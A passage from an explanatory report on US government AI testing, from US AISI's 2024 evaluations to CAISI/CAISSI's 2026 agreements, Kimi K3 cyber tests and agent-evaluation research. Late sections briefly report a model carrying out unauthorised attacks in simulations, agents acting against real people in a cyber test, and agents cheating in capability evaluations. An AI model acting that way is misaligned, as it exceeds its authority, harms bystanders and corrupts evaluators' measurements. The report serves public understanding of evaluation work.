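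The o1 model solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in only one. But no model in either evaluation solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI's scores are based on even fewer tasks. Its o1 evaluation had only 13 apprentice-level challenges. The technical report's summary gives o1's score on them as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's overview give 36%, a difference of about one challenge.

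### The pilot on Llama 3.1

The standard error covers only the choice of tasks, not the many small decisions testers make when they set up a test. A pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes showed how much these decisions can matter. Between October and November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly, so they did not need a company's permission. Their report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, served as material for the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November.

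The pilot was a trial of joint testing and was not meant to produce new findings about Llama's safety. The institutes used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), and general knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU). They acknowledged that the first two were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored so well that their scores could hardly be used to distinguish them. This mattered little because the institutes wanted to see whether they would get the same results from the same model.

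The institutes' scores on the mathematics problems differed at first. Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9%, the British institute at 94.8% and the American institute at 96.4%. Their technical staff, who met weekly, exchanged code and records of the model's answers. They found that the scores differed because the institutes had set different limits on answer length and their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

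Scores varied more on the reading test, this time by design. US AISI wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step before it answered, while the other two institutes gave it only basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. No single score is the correct one, because the right approach depends on what the tester wants to know. Measuring a model's best performance calls for careful instructions, but measuring how it performs for a casual user perhaps does not.

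Only US AISI ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But US AISI gave the worked examples in English for every language, so the test may have favoured English. The network concluded that native speakers should help with such tests in future.

A similar effect appears in US AISI's own results. For the o1 evaluation, it reran the machine-learning tasks on the Sonnet models with more attempts and a higher message limit. The upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version's from 46% to 30%. The detailed o1 results omit one of the original nine tasks, but removing that task from the earlier averages does not explain the fall. These changes are at least as large as most of the gaps between models in the table above, so small differences there, such as 66% against 64%, are almost no evidence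 of which model is better.

### Objections to voluntary testing

Several months before these evaluations, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had criticised this way of working in *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on interviews with dozens of specialists in AI evaluation. The report discusses UK AISI, but most of its argument applies equally to the American institute, which also depended on companies' consent.

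One objection was that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the products people build with it, because safety depends on who uses a system, where and for what. Nobody knows in advance all the uses of a general-purpose model, whereas a drug regulator knows fairly well how patients will take a medicine. According to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, the institute said in a later report that evaluations can be useful but are not enough by themselves to establish safety.

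The two government institutes themselves warned readers in both technical reports not to take the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and partial, and proposed monitoring models in use and studying how much a model helps people with real laboratory work. So the disagreement is mainly about whether governments should rely on such tests, and much less about what the tests prove.

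The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that the version a company submits may differ from the one it later sells. This happened with o1, which the safety institutes tested without some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. The safety institutes made no claims about any other version. In its safety document for o1, OpenAI likewise wrote that they had tested "a version of the o1 model", and left out their results.

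Another concern was that developers can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or not. UK AISI's private challenges offered some protection. Sonnet did slightly worse on them than on the public ones, which may have been because it had seen some of the public ones in training, but the numbers were too small to be sure. US AISI was more exposed because it took its main capability tests from public benchmarks.

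The most serious objection was that the institutes lacked power over companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted legislation to compel companies to provide models and training data, and to let regulators block a release. The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience at George Mason University later made a similar point about Biden's memorandum, arguing that companies might take part unevenly if they had to weigh cooperation against competitive pressure.

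The evaluations answer part of this objection. Within four months of signing the agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic had each provided a model before release, and both received the findings while they could still act on them. That is better than the record the Ada Lovelace Institute described in Britain. But only two companies took part, and both were free to refuse the tests or ignore the findings. Neither of NIST's overviews mentions any change that a company made in response. The public could read the results only after the models were released, four weeks later for Sonnet and 13 days later for o1.

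## 2025 and 2026: Tabassi's departure and the institute's successors

### The departures of early 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revoking order was number 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The institute survived because Biden's order had not created it, but the revocation cancelled the tasks it was set up to carry out and the instruction to make developers report their red-team results.

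The first two executives Raimondo named both left within weeks. On 30 January, Brookings (2025) announced that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative from 10 March. Kelly left the institute in February.

Tabassi's move came ten days after the revocation, but she had probably been discussing the job before Trump took office, since think tanks rarely find a director that quickly. The election may still have influenced her decision. Brookings gave no reason for her departure and pointed out that she had served under both Democratic and Republican administrations.

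The announcement calls her NIST's chief AI advisor and lists the AI Innovation Lab, the AI RMF, her fingerprint algorithm and several committee posts, but does not mention the institute. It therefore does not show whether she remained the institute's chief technology officer until she left NIST or gave up the title earlier.

### From US AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute's guidance was voluntary and its tests needed the developers' consent.

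FedScoop judged that the centre's primary role was more or less the same after the name change, since it would still test AI systems and act as the industry's main contact in government. The clearest addition was an interest in foreign technology. The department wanted to find threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

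The table compares the institute's plans and duties under Biden with the centre's mandate as it appeared in November 2026 on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name.

| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | The centre, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
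| Risks to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious action without human direction, automated building of dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | Safety practices, including the detection of synthetic content | Security practices and voluntary industry standards |
| Foreign systems | Not among its three stated goals | Compare them with American systems, follow their adoption and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
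| Work abroad | Cooperation with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seek US dominance of standards |

The word "demonstrable" could mean only that the centre should test for dangers it can measure, which would be sensible for any laboratory. It could also discourage work on dangers not yet shown to exist, although testers often must look for a danger before they can demonstrate it. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the effect depends on how the centre's leaders read it.

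The mandate also treats American and foreign models differently. NIST lists "covert, malicious behavior" as something to look for in adversaries' systems but not among the risks of American models, although Biden's October 2024 memorandum had told the institute to test whether frontier models could act maliciously on their own. The centre has not ignored the subject in practice, and NIST later published its advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation.

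### Why CAISI became CAISSI

The centre's name changed a second time for reasons unrelated to its work. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, identifies the order as number 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

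The centre was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. NIST now uses "SI systems" to mean AI systems, so the name does not imply that the centre tests only superintelligent ones.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research. CAISI now had agreements with five major American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose 2024 agreements it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called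 the announcement a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

Chris Fall, the centre's new director, defended the agreements in terms Tabassi might have used. "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI," he said, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

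By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST as cited in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. That suggests a much busier programme than in 2024, when the institute published two pre-deployment evaluations. But the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

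The Commerce Department soon removed the details of the new agreements from its website, and the link led to an error message, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The deleted page had said that government scientists would check the three companies' models for weaknesses to cyberattack, potential for military misuse and other national security flaws. Removing the page did not cancel the agreements, but it left the public with less information about what the companies had promised.

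CAISI also reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluations during AI procurement. This could make test results matter more than they did in 2024, because an agency can refuse to buy a model that does badly.

### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

CAISI could test public models without an agreement, and it tested several from China. According to NIST, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. In 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

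Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw them once they are published. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

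One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Early stages include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

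The other test, called The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
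| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given here | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in code execution. A model with a 7% success rate on flaws of this kind would fail all 41 about one time in 20, so Kimi K3's true rate was probably no higher than 7%, while the leading models succeeded almost half the time. Its success rate on complete network attacks is less certain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

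The testers also placed the models on a common scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. Kimi K3's position was less certain than the others' because the testers estimated it from ExploitBench alone, which tests models on flaws from only one piece of software.

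NIST concluded that even one success showed Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than many real attacks because it had no active defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms, and included a deliberately built route to the target.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so the assessment does not compare how well the two groups' safeguards worked.

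In a separate study, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting a leading American model therefore gives defenders perhaps only a few months before a model with similar abilities is available to download.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a new order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

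The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period and rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which are to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. CAISI kept its own agreements and unclassified tests, but another agency would now make the most consequential decision, whether a model needed special treatment.

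The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could miss risks if major developers stayed out, if the government defined the covered models too narrowly or if the review was too short. In the same briefing, it noted that the order provided no new money and reported that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government therefore used compulsion in at least one case, even though its regular testing framework was voluntary.

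### Leadership, independence and missing reports

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired that person within days. Fall took over next. On 21 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that he had resigned after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman still held both posts in early November.

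The White House was meanwhile taking more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

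In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and the same sum NIST had found for the institute in 2024.

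ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer appearing. The halt seems to apply to reports on particular models but not to everything the centre writes. NIST was still seeking comments, due by 22 February 2027, on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives someone doing a task. That guidance could help with a problem the institute admitted in 2024, when it could not say how o1's biology test scores translated into real risk, but it does not replace the test results themselves.

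The British institute, UK AISI, kept publishing. In the autumn of 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Tabassi's work on evaluating AI agents

Tabassi has continued to work on measurement at Brookings, focusing on AI agents. On 14 October 2025, Brookings, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley brought together more than 40 specialists from government, universities, civil society and industry to discuss how to evaluate AI agents. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion. Tabassi is the first of six authors, but the paper reports a workshop, so its ideas should not be credited to her alone.

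The specialists disagreed about what an agent is. Some thought it must be able to use software tools, while others thought it must plan or keep learning. Tabassi and colleagues recommend describing systems by their degree of autonomy, learning and pursuit of goals, because a strict definition based on today's products would soon be out of date.

A bigger difficulty is that an agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, which a single accuracy score does not show. Small errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

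How much reliability matters depends on the purpose of the test. Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten, a rate far too low for an office assistant, but a hacker can run the program ten times and needs only one success. A tester therefore has to decide whether to measure what an agent usually does or the most it can do.

To choose better tests, Tabassi and colleagues turn to three ideas that psychologists and political scientists already use:

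- **Construct validity:** whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model that finds the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the task.
- **Content validity:** whether the test covers enough of that ability. Flaws in a single browser engine, for example, cover only a small part of hacking.
- **Predictive validity:** whether the score forecasts what will happen in real use.

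Tabassi's fingerprint quality score was an early exercise in predictive validity. This is much harder to achieve with agents than with fingerprint matchers, which do one narrow job, because an agent may work for hours among people, software and other agents that react to it.

The paper recommends testing agents in environments that differ from those they trained in, running controlled pilots with real users, and monitoring systems after release. It also recommends that testers report cost along with performance, because a developer can often raise a score by letting the agent use more computing power. Agents should also keep detailed logs so an investigator can find out what they did and which alternatives they considered. Tabassi and colleagues leave open how much to log and how to make the logs readable.

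UK AISI's work supports some of these concerns. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also showed that raising the limits on computing power changed both an agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A safety decision based on a single score could therefore be wrong even if the tester recorded the score correctly.

Brookings' 2026 paper *Agentic AI Evaluation* sets out plans for further workshops, a research roadmap, standard benchmarks and open-source tools. It is better at identifying problems than at solving them, and offers no tested method for judging an agent that works for a week or for predicting how large groups of agents will behave. Its only comment on the bodies that followed US AISI is that the work of AI safety and security institutes shows the need for standardised, transparent and reproducible methods.

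### Who shapes the measurements

Better methods may not be enough if the companies being tested have too much influence over the testing. Gasser and co-authors argued in 2026 that the AI industry shapes how it is measured. Tabassi and colleagues accept part of this concern. They warn that competition encourages developers to train for high benchmark scores without improving their products, and that the expense of good evaluations limits who can run them. They also doubt that grants alone can support independent evaluators. They call for research into other sources of funding but do not recommend one.

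CAISI's record partly supports the argument. American developers decide whether to give the centre access to a model before release. The assessments of named models described above, from Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3, all concern Chinese systems, which the centre could test without a confidential agreement with the developer. Security may also be a reason to keep results on unreleased American models private. Still, the public learned more about weaknesses in Moonshot's models than in models from the companies that had signed agreements.

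However, industry involvement does not make a measurement wrong. NIST's face recognition tests depended on vendors' algorithms and still exposed their failures. ExploitBench came from a university, and anyone can examine it. The companies probably have the most influence over which models outsiders may test, how long they may test them, and what they may publish. Better benchmarks would do little to change that. Public money would help only in part, since CAISSI needs the companies' permission rather than their fees.
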